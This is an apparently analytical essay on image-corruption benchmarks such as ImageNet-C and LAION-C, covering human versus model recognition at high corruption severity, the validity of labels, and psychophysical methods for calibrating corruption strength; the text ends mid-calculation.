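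Changing how a network is trained, without changing its design, can even reverse which of two corruptions causes more errors. With ordinary training, ResNet-50's error is 68.6% on blue noise and 49.4% on a checkerboard pattern that covers parts of the picture. With AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training image, its error is 43.2% on blue noise and 46.1% on the checkerboard.

Mintun and colleagues attribute this to similarity between the training alterations and the test corruptions. In their experiments on small images, a network generally made fewer errors on a corruption if some of its training images had been altered in a visually similar way, even if none had that exact corruption. Five other networks that didn't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent gap between the two benchmarks, though their errors still differed by up to 3.4 points.

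Even closely related corruptions that produce similar errors in one model can affect another model differently. Gaussian and shot noise have similar strengths at each level, and AlexNet's average errors on them are 88.6% and 89.4%. In *SwordBench*, however, CLIP's accuracy starts to drop visibly at level 3 for Gaussian noise but only at level 4 for shot noise.

There is no particular reason to expect any of these networks to match human vision. The human experiments on noise and contrast suggested that level 5 contrast is harder for people than level 5 Gaussian noise. Averaged over the levels, the 2026 network also makes more errors on contrast (79.8% against 76.7%), while AlexNet makes more on Gaussian noise (88.6% against 85.3%). This comparison is loose, but without the human data there would be no way to tell which network's ordering is closer to that of people.

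### When model error is enough

Matching severity by model error takes little effort and is easy to repeat. Press and colleagues collected 463 million ResNet-50 predictions, nearly 4,000 times the number of answers Shen and colleagues got from 7,718 participants. Anyone with the same network weights and images can repeat the calculation and should get almost the same numbers, whereas a new group of viewers would give somewhat different ones.

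Matching severity by model error is also reasonable when the aim is to compare models. Press and colleagues needed a test whose difficulty stayed constant, so that a fall in accuracy would mean that an adaptation method was failing. For that purpose, it didn't matter whether people would find the images equally hard. The test exposed failures that hadn't appeared on the level 5 images. One method, ETA, looked stable on those images but fell to 1.1% accuracy on CCC-Medium, far below the 17.3% of a network that didn't adapt.

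The scale can also apply to other networks to some extent. Press and colleagues report that vision transformers also have stable accuracy on CCC, even though CCC was calibrated with ResNet-50. In *NEO* (2025), another study of test-time adaptation, ViT-Large beats ViT-Small by 19 to 24 points on glass blur, zoom blur and snow with every adaptation method tested. A larger network of the same family may therefore raise accuracy by similar amounts across corruptions, leaving their relative severity mostly unchanged.

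Comparing models is less reliable when some of them, but not the reference, were trained on images that resemble the test corruptions. Dividing by the reference's error can't correct for that advantage. A sensible precaution is to repeat the matching with several networks that differ in design and training, and to trust only the matches they agree on.

Some researchers use model accuracy to fill gaps in human data. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) softens the training labels of altered images, and one of its rules for how much to soften them uses human vision studies where they exist and model accuracy where they don't. This is fairly low-risk for choosing training settings, because a bad choice shows up as lower test accuracy, but a bad estimate of what people can recognize would go unnoticed until someone tested people.

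## How often does severity 5 leave the object unrecognizable?

No known study reports how accurately people name the objects in ImageNet-C's level 5 images, but older experiments allow rough estimates for five of the 15 corruption types. At a brief glance, people would probably recognize most objects under Gaussian noise, shot noise and defocus blur, and most large objects under pixelation. They would probably recognize only about half under reduced contrast.

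An image counts as unrecognizable here if fewer than half of viewers could name the object at an everyday level, such as "dog", given unlimited time. Most of the experiments instead measured average accuracy after a fifth of a second, so estimates based on them probably overstate the damage.

### The closest thing to a human check

*ImageNet-Hard* (2023) collects pictures that a strong classifier gets wrong, some of them corrupted ImageNet photographs. The researchers remade ImageNet-C from full-sized photographs because the official version crops each photograph to its centre before corrupting it, which sometimes cuts out the object. They ran CLIP on 19 corruption types and chose six on which it did badly: impulse noise, frost, fog, snow, brightness and zoom blur. They kept a picture only if CLIP got all 324 zoomed versions of it wrong.

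One researcher then checked the labels of 13,630 pictures and flagged 3,133 as ambiguous. Three students judged every flagged picture and 38 others judged 50 each, choosing to accept the label, reject it or answer "not sure". The researchers removed 2,280 of the flagged pictures (73%).

The 73% figure does not measure how many images were unrecognizable, because the students were judging a proposed label. Someone who knows that a foggy picture should contain a toucan may find a beak they would otherwise have missed. The pool also included uncorrupted photographs and sketches from other collections.

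The rule for keeping a picture was also strict. Either all three students had to accept the label, or two of them and everyone in the larger group who saw the picture. The larger group made 1,900 judgments, so if its members were shown flagged pictures independently at random, about 54% of those pictures were seen by no one in that group and needed all three students to accept the label. If each student independently has an 80% chance of accepting a label, all three accept it 51% of the time.

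Some labels were also wrong before any corruption. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, checked ImageNet-Hard against a newer relabeling of ImageNet, in which people drew a box around each noticeable object. Even after the cleanup, 32% of ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet pictures had no correct label. Corruption can't explain those errors, because the relabeling used the original, clean photographs.

### Noise and contrast

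The 2017 noise experiment provides the best conversion. If only the ratio of noise to contrast matters, level 5 Gaussian noise on an ordinary photograph is equivalent to a noise width of 0.20 on that experiment's faded ones. People scored 75.1% at a width of 0.10 and 45.6% at 0.35. A straight line between these points gives

75.1 - (0.20 - 0.10)/(0.35 - 0.10) × (75.1 - 45.6) = 63%

This estimate may be too low, because ImageNet-C adds noise separately to red, green and blue, and the noise partly cancels out when the channels are combined into brightness. With the usual greyscale weights (30% red, 59% green and 11% blue), the standard deviation of the noise in brightness is about 0.25 instead of 0.38. The equivalent width is then 0.13 and the expected accuracy is 72%.

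People scored 80.5% on the faded photographs without noise. The estimates of 63% and 72% with noise therefore mean that people fail to recognize between 12 and 23% of the objects they could recognize without it, after correcting for lucky guesses. Clipping to pure black and white could make the loss larger, and more viewing time would probably make it smaller. Shot noise is slightly stronger at level 5, so its estimated accuracy is one or two percentage points lower.

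The contrast results need no conversion, because the 2017 experiment included images reduced to 5% of their original contrast, as in ImageNet-C at level 5. The published figures for JPEG files imply that people scored at most 47.6% on these images, compared with 86.6% at full contrast. After correction for guessing, this means people failed to recognize at least 49% of the objects they could recognize at full contrast.

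The JPEG compression in that experiment probably exaggerates the loss. Lossless files raised accuracy by an average of 2.7 points across eight contrasts, with most of the gain at low contrast. If the whole gain were split equally among 3, 5 and 10% contrast, it would be about 7 points at each. Accuracy at level 5 could then be as high as 55%, which is still a loss of around 40%.

The objects are faint at this level, but much of the information is still in the file. About 13 of the usual 256 brightness steps remain between black and white. A program can recover a coarse version of the photograph by multiplying every difference in brightness by 20, which a person looking at the file on a screen can't do.

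### Blur, pixelation and fog

Level 5 defocus blur is roughly equal to a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. Geirhos and colleagues tested people at 3 and 7 pixels on images of the same size, so human accuracy at level 5 lies between their two results. Their paper only plots the human results, but the data from every experiment are online, so researchers could calculate the accuracy at both strengths. Shen and colleagues' scale of visual change allows a rougher estimate.

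On that scale, people averaged 82% for glass blur, and their curve for defocus blur was not significantly different. ImageNet-C's defocus blur reaches a visual change of about 0.8. Suppose accuracy stays level at first and then falls in a straight line to 6%, which is guessing, at a visual change of 1:

- If people score 90% on clean images, an average of 82% puts the start of the fall at 0.81. They would still score 90% on the most blurred images.
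- If they score 95% on clean images, the fall has to start at 0.71, and they would score 67% at a visual change of 0.8.

A real curve is less steep, so these figures are approximate. They also average over large and small objects. The level 5 blur disc is 21 pixels across, which would blend a bird 40 pixels wide into its surroundings but leave the outline of a dog 200 pixels wide visible.

The most useful evidence on pixelation comes from CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 × 32 pixels. About 50 people voted on the contents of each test picture, and Guo reports that the most common vote differed from the label on only 0.8% of the pictures. Level 5 pixelation leaves 56 × 56 blocks, about three times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture has pixels.

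Torralba's *How many pixels make an image?* (2009) reached a similar conclusion for whole scenes. At 32 × 32 colour pixels, people could name four or five of the objects in a scene with 80% accuracy, even though some were unrecognizable on their own. People evidently use the rest of the scene to identify such objects.

Both results somewhat overstate how recognizable objects in ImageNet-C are. The most common vote can be right even if 20 of the 50 voters are wrong, and the voters chose among only ten categories. The objects in CIFAR-10 also tend to fill the frame. An object in ImageNet-C has to span 57% of the picture's width to be 32 blocks wide at level 5, and the 40-pixel bird is only 10 blocks wide. Pixelation therefore probably leaves most large objects recognizable, but the share of small objects that remain recognizable is unknown.

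Fog is harder to estimate because it adds a cloud pattern as well as reducing contrast. At level 5, a photograph whose brightest value is 1 keeps 25% of its contrast. People scored 80.5% at 30% contrast, so the loss of contrast alone would lower their score to about 80% or a little lower. The cloud pattern can span three-quarters of the brightness scale, three times the range left to the photograph.

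The noise experiment included a similar mixture. At a noise width of 0.35, the photographs had 30% contrast, the noise spanned 70% of the brightness scale, and people scored 45.6%. That score is not a sound estimate for fog, because noise is a fine speckle, while a patch of fog can be as big as a wing or a wheel. A patch might hide the part that identifies the object or miss the object entirely. So 80% is a rough upper limit for fog, and there is no good basis for a lower limit.

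| Corruption type at level 5 | Human evidence used | Expected accuracy, everyday categories | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Uniform noise, width 0.13 to 0.20 | 63 to 72% | Inferred |
| Contrast | 5% contrast, JPEG files | At most 48%, or about 55% with milder compression | Inferred |
| Defocus blur | Blur at a visual change of 0.8 | 67 to 90% | Inferred |
| Pixelation | Pictures 32 pixels wide | Perhaps 80% or more for large objects | Inferred |
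| Fog | 30% contrast without fog | At most about 80% | Unknown |

None of these estimates should be graded "measured". The rates for the other nine types, not counting shot noise, are also unknown. Impulse noise and glass blur may well resemble similar corruptions, but the published results don't show how much they change an image's appearance at level 5. For brightness, the rate probably depends heavily on the photograph, because level 5 turns every grey that is lighter than mid-grey into white.

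### Claims without human data

Researchers who use ImageNet-C disagree about whether people can recognize its images, and neither side has tested people on level 5. *SwordBench* excludes level 5 on the grounds that the damage often obscures the object. It supports this with example pictures with fog, frost and Gaussian noise, and a chart of CLIP's accuracy, which drops most at level 5.

"Often" is probably too strong for Gaussian noise. If the estimate above is about right, people would recognize well over half of the objects at a glance, and *SwordBench* uses only ten classes, which should make the task easier. "Often" would be easier to defend for the contrast corruption. Leaving out a doubtful level is still a sensible precaution when the aim is to compare methods, since the comparison doesn't depend on the hardest images.

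*MoireDB* (Matsuo, Hayamizu and colleagues, 2025) claims the opposite, that people can identify corrupted images with high accuracy. It doesn't distinguish between severity levels. Its experiments measure how well networks classify small corrupted images after training with striped interference patterns, and include no human viewers.

Geirhos and colleagues tested human recognition in twelve experiments, none of which included rain or snow. Their data therefore don't support the claim in their introduction that raindrops or snowflakes in front of an object leave human recognition largely unimpaired. The claim matches everyday experience, but ImageNet-C's snow is a computer effect whose strength Hendrycks and Dietterich chose, so experience of real snow is a poor guide to level 5.

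A published bar chart of ResNet-50's accuracy on normal and degraded ImageNet pictures shows human accuracy as a shaded band above 90%, even for the degraded pictures. People score roughly that on clean pictures. Dodge and Karam's viewers averaged 92.9% on clean photographs of dogs, and their accuracy fell as blur or noise increased. Human accuracy above 90% is believable for mild corruption, but the noise and contrast experiments rule it out as a general figure for strongly corrupted pictures shown briefly.

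People may disagree about whether severity 5 is too harsh partly because they have looked at different corruptions. Someone who looks at contrast images at that level will conclude that the benchmark is unfair, while someone who looks at defocus blur will see little to object to. Researchers also usually know the label, which makes a faint object easier to find.

### Can model accuracy fill the gap?

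Accuracy on level 5 images has risen a lot. ResNet-50 gets 18.0% of them right on average. Li and colleagues tested newer models, many trained on huge collections of web images, and report that average accuracy on ImageNet-C stays close to or above 60%, with little decline from level 1 to level 5. The caption of their graph doesn't give the number of answer classes, and 60% is much harder to reach with 1,000 classes than with 16.

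In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues applied ImageNet-C's corruptions to photographs from the 16 broad categories of LAION-C, their own benchmark. The models' scores levelled off on ImageNet-C but still varied widely on LAION-C. They think ImageNet-C's corruptions may have been in the models' training data, since blurred and compressed pictures are common on the web.

If the graph's average holds at level 5, the best of these models must classify at least about 60% of those images correctly. That is far better than guessing, so most level 5 images must contain some evidence of the label. Models released after 2025 may well do better.

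A network's correct answer doesn't show that a person could see the object. The network may use information that is too faint for human eyes, as with low contrast, or information in the background. For example, a network that detects open water behind frost can guess "boat" without detecting any of the boat. Li and colleagues think networks probably use background cues on some of LAION-C's images, where stickers cover nearly the whole object.

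In another of their corruptions, geometric shapes cover 93% of the object on average at the top level. A large network scored 6.3% on these images, no better than guessing. After the researchers trained it on other photographs with the same corruptions, it scored 73.7%. The images therefore contained enough information to identify most of the objects, despite the low first score. Li and colleagues suggest that the trained network probably relies on features that people don't use.

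People and models also succeed on different images. Li and colleagues measured this on LAION-C with error consistency, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement - expected agreement)/(1 - expected agreement)

A κ of 1 means that two observers fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance. Between people and models, κ reached at most about 0.4. Suppose a person and a model each get 60% of images right. They would agree on 52% by chance, and with κ = 0.4 they agree on 71%. On the other 29%, only one of them is right, and half the time it is the model, so the person fails on about 24% of the images that the model gets right.

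Dodge and Karam likewise found no significant correlation between the errors of people and networks, although people made too few errors at some distortion strengths for a reliable comparison. A high model score is therefore weak evidence that people can recognize the objects in a given condition, and even weaker evidence that they can recognize the object in any single image.

Model failures are also a poor sign that an image is illegible. Guo found 1,892 clean ImageNet photographs that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict from the relabeling, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labeled pictures of a single object where no classifier named anything in the picture. A collection of level 5 images that every model fails on would include many mislabeled images along with the ruined ones.

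### The missing study

Testing people directly would not be very expensive. One design would use 16 versions of each of 200 photographs, one clean and one for each corruption type at level 5. Each viewer would see every photograph once, in a randomly assigned version, so nobody could answer from memory. With ten viewers per version, the study would need 160 people and 32,000 answers, fewer than half the number collected in the 2018 experiments. At 10 seconds per answer, each person would spend about 33 minutes.

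Viewers should have unlimited time and be free to move back from the screen. They could choose among everyday categories or answer "can't tell". Asking them to click on the object would also help, because a viewer who answers "boat" but clicks on a patch of frost has probably guessed from the surrounding water.

Researchers also need to show people the clean versions, so that they can calculate losses only from photographs people recognize without corruption. Guo puts the share of wrong labels in ImageNet's validation set at 11.1%, or about 22 photographs in a random sample of 200. Some of these errors wouldn't matter with everyday categories, since a terrier labeled as the wrong breed is still a dog, but others would be mistaken for effects of the corruption. The clean versions should have the same crop as the corrupted ones, because cropping may have removed the object.

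Suppose 200 photographs pass that test and viewers fail to recognize 10% of them under one corruption type. The uncertainty depends on the number of photographs:

| Photographs | Unrecognized | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 4 to 21% |
| 200 | 10% | 7 to 15% |
| 800 | 10% | 8 to 12% |

Ten viewers are enough to classify most images as recognizable or not. If 70% of people can recognize a picture, there is only about a 5% chance that fewer than half of the ten will. Pictures that about half of people recognize will often be misclassified, but the study could report the full spread of recognition rates as well as the share of images below one half.

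With 200 photographs, the study could easily distinguish a corruption type that makes the object unrecognizable in 10% of images from one that does so in 40%. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 10% from 15%, it would need nearly 700 photographs per type if each type had its own photographs. Using the same photographs for every type should reduce that number, because a small bird in a cluttered tree is likely to be hard to recognize under any corruption.

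## Is a label still valid when people cannot recognize the object but a model can?

Whether the label is still valid depends on what it means. "Toucan" could mean that a person would see a toucan in this image, or that the photograph showed a toucan before it was corrupted. Both meanings apply to a clean photograph of a toucan, but only the second applies once people can no longer recognize the bird. Models can sometimes still recognize an object when people can't, as VGG-16 did for some of the faintest pictures in the contrast experiment.

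Researchers have at least three standards for deciding whether an image belongs in a test when a model can recognize the object but people cannot, and a single paper can rely on more than one.

### Three standards for a fair test

Under the human standard, a test image is fair only if people can recognize the object in it. People made ImageNet's labels by looking at photographs, so a label records what people see. If people can't find the toucan in a corrupted image, they can't confirm the label by looking at that image.

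Hu and colleagues add a safety argument. Vision software is taking over tasks that people do by eye, such as driving, so it should at least handle every change that people can. They require its accuracy within the human-tolerated range to be no lower than on the original images. This is only a minimum, and failures outside that range still matter, because a car that can detect a pedestrian in fog too thick for a human driver is better than one that can't.

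The same pedestrian is a good argument for the original-label standard, under which the label stays true however degraded the copy is, because the pedestrian is on the road whether or not anyone can see them. ImageNet-C's scoring follows this standard. Li and colleagues assume something similar for their benchmark, LAION-C, writing that P(Y|X), the probability of a label Y given an image X, stays the same under their corruptions.

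The original label is hard to defend as the right answer for the worst images. Suppose someone lowers the contrast of a toucan photograph and a truck photograph until both become the same grey rectangle. Each label still describes its original photograph, but the rectangle gives no evidence for either, so no viewer could reliably get both right. If a corruption does this to 40% of the images in a test with 16 equally common categories, even a perfect viewer would have to guess on those images and could expect an accuracy of only 60% + 40%/16, or 62.5%.

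Under the learnability standard, a test is fair as long as some system can learn to solve it. This excludes the grey rectangles but allows images that are merely hard for people, without assuming that human eyesight is the best possible. The standard is also easy to apply, because it requires a training run instead of human observers.

### How people and models did on LAION-C

Li and colleagues built LAION-C from six deliberately artificial corruption types, which they hoped models had not met in training:

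- Mosaic replaces each tile of the photograph with a small picture of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the photograph sideways and pulls its colours apart.
- Vertical Lines redraws the photograph as short, slanted strokes.
- Luminance Checkerboard lightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14 × 14 grid.
- Geometric Shapes covers the photograph with up to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures.
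- Stickers pastes on up to 1,200 small patches of other ImageNet photographs.

Each type has five levels, and the benchmark uses 273 photographs from each of 16 broad categories, for a total of 131,040 images. Li and colleagues tuned the levels to run from near-perfect accuracy to chance. At the top level, they wanted either people or ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, to be guessing. ViT-B's failure alone was enough, so the top level doesn't mark a human threshold.

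Nineteen students judged 600 images each in a dark laboratory, 11,400 trials in total. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on a category. Each person apparently saw only two of the six corruption types, so each type had about six observers. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five levels. The last two columns are for ViT-H, a larger vision transformer, before and after training on the LAION-C corruptions.

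| Corruption type | Average observer | Best observer | Best model without this training | ViT-H before | ViT-H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
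| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 |

The best models beat the best observers by 18 to 41 points on Luminance Checkerboard, Geometric Shapes and Stickers. On the other three types, the gap is under 5 points and could be due to chance, because each observer judged only about 300 images per type.

EVA-G, the model with the highest overall score, averages 67.5%, compared with 47.0% for the average observer. About 94% of that lead comes from Luminance Checkerboard, Geometric Shapes and Stickers. On Mosaic and Glitched, EVA-G does no better than the average observer.

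Models had already caught up with people in the 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues, but LAION-C's observers had more than twelve times as long to look at each picture as that study's observers did. The models in this comparison are from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may be further ahead.

### What does fine-tuning prove?

To check that LAION-C was solvable, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-H on more than 336,000 photographs from ImageNet's training set with the LAION-C corruptions applied. Its accuracy rose from 51.2 to 93.6% on Vertical Lines and from 24.6 to 67.4% on Stickers. The test photographs came from the separate validation set, so the model must have learned to use information in the corrupted images that is related to the label. Most LAION-C images therefore still contain usable information.

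Level 5 Stickers is an exception to the averages. The fine-tuned model got only 14.3% right, when guessing would give 6.25%. On level 5 Mosaic it got 47.7%. The strongest Stickers images barely meet the learnability standard, under which a model's success shows that the information needed to identify the object is still there. But the low score shows only that one model didn't learn to use that information after one round of training, not that the information is missing, and Li and colleagues think more careful fine-tuning might do better.

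Some of the published figures also conflict. ViT-H's starting scores on the five levels of Geometric Shapes average 12%, but the summary lists 64.4%. For Stickers, the starting scores average 45% and the final scores average 61%, but the summary lists 24.6% and 67.4%. The size of the improvement on these two types is therefore uncertain. The 6.3% starting score on the strongest level of Geometric Shapes is also uncertain, though the 73.7% score after training is consistent with the summary.

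It is also unclear what the model learned from fine-tuning. Li and colleagues suspect it learned features that people don't use, and level 5 Mosaic suggests what these might be. The tiles at that level appear to be 28 pixels wide, which would reduce a 224-pixel-wide photograph to little more than an 8-by-8 grid of average colours. The grid can't show a mast or a rudder, but it can show pale blue above dark blue, which is a fair reason to guess "boat". A model that gets nearly half of these images right has probably learned how colours are arranged in typical photographs of each category.

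Researchers could test this by cutting the object out of each photograph, corrupting what remains, and repeating the training. If accuracy hardly fell, the signal would be in the background, and a high score would be weak evidence that a model recognizes objects.

Luminance Checkerboard is a different case because nothing covers the object. Wherever the change hasn't pushed colours to pure black or white, a program could even out the squares, and a person could then confirm that the image shows a toucan. A program can also stretch the contrast of images with ImageNet-C's contrast corruption. Even a supporter of the human standard could accept these labels, because people can check them once the image is repaired. No such repair can recover a toucan from under 1,200 stickers. A correct answer on a low-contrast image is therefore evidence that the model can detect differences too faint for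 people to see, while a correct answer on the strongest Stickers images is closer to a well-informed guess.

### Do people and models fail on the same images?

A model could beat people by using the same features more effectively or by using different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency, the κ used earlier, as a way to investigate this. For two observers with accuracies p1 and p2 and unrelated errors, the agreement expected by chance is

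p1·p2 + (1 - p1)(1 - p2)

According to the same paper, consistent errors are necessary but not sufficient to show a shared strategy. For example, two sorting programs can use different methods and always produce the same list.

Li and colleagues report κ values between people and models on LAION-C of 0 to 0.4 in their text and 0.15 to 0.45 in a figure caption. They conclude that models that rival or surpass people still use different strategies from them. This is probably right, but κ is weaker evidence for it than it seems.

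κ can't be high when two observers differ greatly in accuracy, as Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) emphasize in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. On Geometric Shapes, the best model scores 81.0% and the average observer 34.3%. Even if the model correctly classified every image that people did, κ could not exceed 0.22. On Glitched, where the scores are 78.2% and 71.0%, the limit is 0.81. A low κ on Geometric Shapes could therefore mean only that the model is more accurate. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) also attributes the low consistency between people and networks in earlier work at least partly to differences in accuracy.

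Combining easy and hard images has the opposite effect, and Li and colleagues appear to have calculated κ across all the images at once. Suppose a person and a model each get 90% of mildly corrupted images right and 10% of severely corrupted ones, with equal numbers of both, and their errors within each group are unrelated. They agree on 82% of the images, compared with the 50% expected by chance when each has an overall accuracy of 50%. This gives a κ of 0.64, although the only similarity between their errors is that both make more of them on severely corrupted images.

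LAION-C also has no human baseline for κ. Each image in the experiment received only one human answer, so nobody can calculate how consistently people fail on the same images. The 2021 data do allow this calculation, and they show that people agree more with one another than with models. Klein and colleagues found that this gap held up when they added confidence intervals, but that many of the differences between individual models did not. The evidence that people and models use different strategies is therefore fairly strong for the 2021 images and more tentative for LAION-C.

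### Scores on either side of the human threshold

When people can recognize the object in an image, a model that misclassifies it makes an error most people wouldn't make. Such images meet all three standards, and accuracy on them is a reasonable measure of human-like robustness.

Once people can't recognize the object, accuracy measures how much label-related information a model can extract from any source. The designer of a fog camera may want to know this, if the information comes from the object. But a high score there isn't evidence that the model sees as people do, and a low score doesn't make it worse than people. LAION-C also gives no credit for declining to answer. Li and colleagues told GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to guess even if they recognized nothing, although "can't tell" would often be the most useful answer from a system in a car.

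The change at the threshold is gradual. Xu and colleagues sorted the conditions from the 2021 study into four groups by how hard they were for people. They left out the hardest group, where people performed at chance, because people's errors no longer formed a common pattern that a model could match. In the other groups, people tended to fail on the same images when the corruption was moderate, and their errors varied more from person to person when it was severe.

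The ranking of models also changed with severity. Convolutional networks, the family that includes AlexNet and ResNet-50, made more human-like errors than vision transformers under moderate corruption, but less human-like errors under severe corruption. Researchers who compare models with people should therefore report moderate and severe conditions separately, as well as removing the images that no one can recognize.

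The same score can thus mean different things for different corruptions at ImageNet-C's level 5. If the earlier estimates are about right, a network that names 60% of objects correctly, using everyday categories, would do worse than people on defocus blur but better than people on reduced contrast.

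## How can corruption strength be set to a human threshold?

Vision and hearing scientists have standard methods for finding the stimulus strength at which people reach a chosen accuracy, such as 70%. A benchmark designer could apply these methods to each corruption type and give the same level number to strengths that people find equally hard. This would take tens of thousands of answers from participants, which is within the range of existing studies. Photographs of objects also need precautions that simpler test images don't. No known corruption benchmark has set its levels this way.

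### Fixed strengths and a fitted curve

The simplest procedure is the method of constant stimuli, in which the experimenter fixes the strengths in advance:

1. Choose several strengths, from one where nearly everyone is right to one where people are almost guessing.
2. Show many images at each strength, in random order.
3. Record the share of correct answers at each strength.
4. Fit a psychometric function to those shares.

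In their noise and contrast experiments, Geirhos and colleagues followed the first three steps, then joined the two points nearest 50% with a straight line. A fitted curve uses all the points, so an unlucky result at one strength affects the estimated threshold less.

Wichmann and Hill fit the curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes the recorded answers most probable. If viewers gave n answers at strength x and r of them were correct, that strength contributes

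r × log psi(x) + (n - r) × log(1 - psi(x))

and a computer searches for the curve with the highest total over all strengths. Suppose 42 of 60 answers are correct at one strength. A curve that predicts 70% there makes this result about 3.7 times as probable as a curve that predicts 60%.

Wichmann and Hill also simulated how many trials are needed to fit a curve. Their simulated observer chose between two answers at six strengths, which they spaced in seven ways. With 120 trials in total, the estimates were unreliable for some spacings. With 480 or more, they were essentially unbiased for all seven, provided that the fit allowed for lapses.

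### Staircases

The method of constant stimuli wastes trials when the experimenter wants only one point on the curve, because many of the images are far too easy or too hard. With adaptive methods, the experimenter sets each new strength based on the observer's earlier answers.

The staircase is the oldest of these methods still in wide use. It makes the task harder after a correct answer and easier after an error, and it settles where people are right half the time. *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) lists variants that settle at other accuracies. One makes the task harder only after three correct answers in a row, and easier after any error.

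To see where it settles, let p be the probability of a correct answer at the current strength. The corruption gets stronger if the viewer is right three times running, which has probability p³. It gets weaker if the viewer makes an error on the first, second or third image, which has probability

(1 - p) + p(1 - p) + p²(1 - p) = 1 - p³

The two moves are equally likely when p³ = 1/2, so p = 0.794. At milder strengths, p is higher and the staircase tends to move toward stronger corruption. If the corruption gets too strong, it tends to move back, so it hovers around the strength at which people answer correctly 79.4% of the time. Requiring two correct answers in a row gives 70.7%, and requiring four gives 84.1%.

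The threshold estimate is the average of the strengths at which the staircase changed direction. Levitt recommends starting with large steps, shrinking them, and continuing until there are at least six or eight reversals. A first step twice the ideal size reduces the procedure's efficiency by about 25%, while a first step half the ideal size eliminates nearly all of it, because the staircase takes too long to reach the threshold. Mixing two staircases at random keeps viewers from working out the rule.

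### QUEST

A staircase with a three-correct rule uses only the last few answers to choose the next strength. QUEST, which Watson and Pelli published in 1983, uses all of them. King-Smith and colleagues (1994), in *Efficient and Unbiased Modifications of the QUEST Threshold Method*, explain how it works:

1. Give each possible threshold a starting probability, based on earlier experience.
2. Show an image at the most probable threshold.
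3. Multiply each threshold's probability by the chance of the viewer's actual answer if that threshold were the true one. This is Bayes' theorem, apart from rescaling the results to add up to 1.
4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities.

This invented run uses Gaussian noise and 16 possible answers. It includes only five candidate thresholds, each about 1.4 times the last, while real software uses many more. The guess rate is 6.25%, the lapse rate is 2%, and F = 1/(1 + (x/T)⁴), where x is the noise and T is the threshold. The starting probabilities centre on a threshold of 0.60, roughly where the 2017 noise experiment suggested that accuracy falls to 50%.

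The first image has noise of 0.60, and the viewer gets it wrong. An error would have had an 88% chance if the threshold were 0.30, but only a 7% chance if it were 1.20. Multiplying and rescaling raises the probability of 0.30 from 10 to 18% and lowers that of 1.20 from 10 to 2%. The table follows four trials, with rounded percentages:

| Noise shown | Answer | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.20 | Average threshold |
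|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | Wrong | 18 | 31 | 40 | 9 | 2 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | Wrong | 27 | 39 | 31 | 3 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.42 | Right | 12 | 37 | 46 | 5 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | Wrong | 17 | 46 | 36 | 2 | 0 | 0.46 |

The most probable threshold jumps between 0.60 and 0.42, while the average, which I've taken on a logarithmic scale, moves more smoothly.

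In simulations, King-Smith and colleagues estimated thresholds more precisely when they showed each image at the mean of the threshold's probability distribution rather than at its most probable value. Psychtoolbox, a software package for vision experiments, offers both options. *jsQUEST* runs the QUEST method in a web browser, which makes it practical to test viewers online.

### Slope, and more than one setting

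QUEST treats the slope of the curve as known. According to *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds*, a study of depth vision, researchers often fix the slope because estimating it takes many more trials, but a wrong value can bias the threshold estimate.

The psi method, which Kontsevich and Tyler published in 1999, estimates both threshold and slope. It keeps a probability for every combination of the two. Before each trial, it calculates how uncertain those probabilities would be after a correct answer and after an error at each corruption strength, weights the two outcomes by their chances, and picks the strength with the lowest expected uncertainty.

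The psi method spreads images across corruption strengths because an image exactly at the threshold carries little information about slope: steep and shallow curves predict the same accuracy there. Levitt's calculations favour a compromise of strengths at about 16 and 84% on the underlying curve, which gives roughly 70% of the best possible precision for both threshold and slope. A later version of the method, described in Palamedes Toolbox's *Psi or Psi-marginal adaptive method*, can also allow for an unknown lapse rate without using trials solely to measure it.

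Some ImageNet-C corruptions have more than one setting. Fog has an amount and a smoothness, so its threshold is a line through many pairs of values. Watson's *QUEST+* extends QUEST to several settings at once, but the experimenter still has to supply a formula relating accuracy to the settings. AEPsych, software that Owen and colleagues presented in 2021, needs no such formula. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates accuracy at untested settings from results at nearby ones. *Accelerating Psychometric Screening Tests With Bayesian Active Differential Selection* (2020) uses the same kind of model for hearing tests.

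A Gaussian process needs a kernel, a rule for how similar the results at two settings should be. In *NEST*, Bruin, Kosinka and Tursun (2024) note that the wrong kernel can hurt performance and the right one isn't always obvious. They use a neural network instead. For fog, it would be simpler to fix the fog's smoothness and vary only its amount.

### From two curves to five matched levels

Once there is a fitted curve, a designer can choose five target accuracies and solve for the strengths that produce them. Suppose the targets are 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50%, so that people still recognize about half the objects at level 5. With 16 answers and a 2% lapse rate, the first step is to convert the target accuracy p to a height on the underlying curve:

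F = (p - 0.0625)/(1 - 0.0625 - 0.02)

For a target of 70%, F is 0.695. Suppose the fitted curve for Gaussian noise is F = 1/(1 + (x/0.6)³). Solving for x gives

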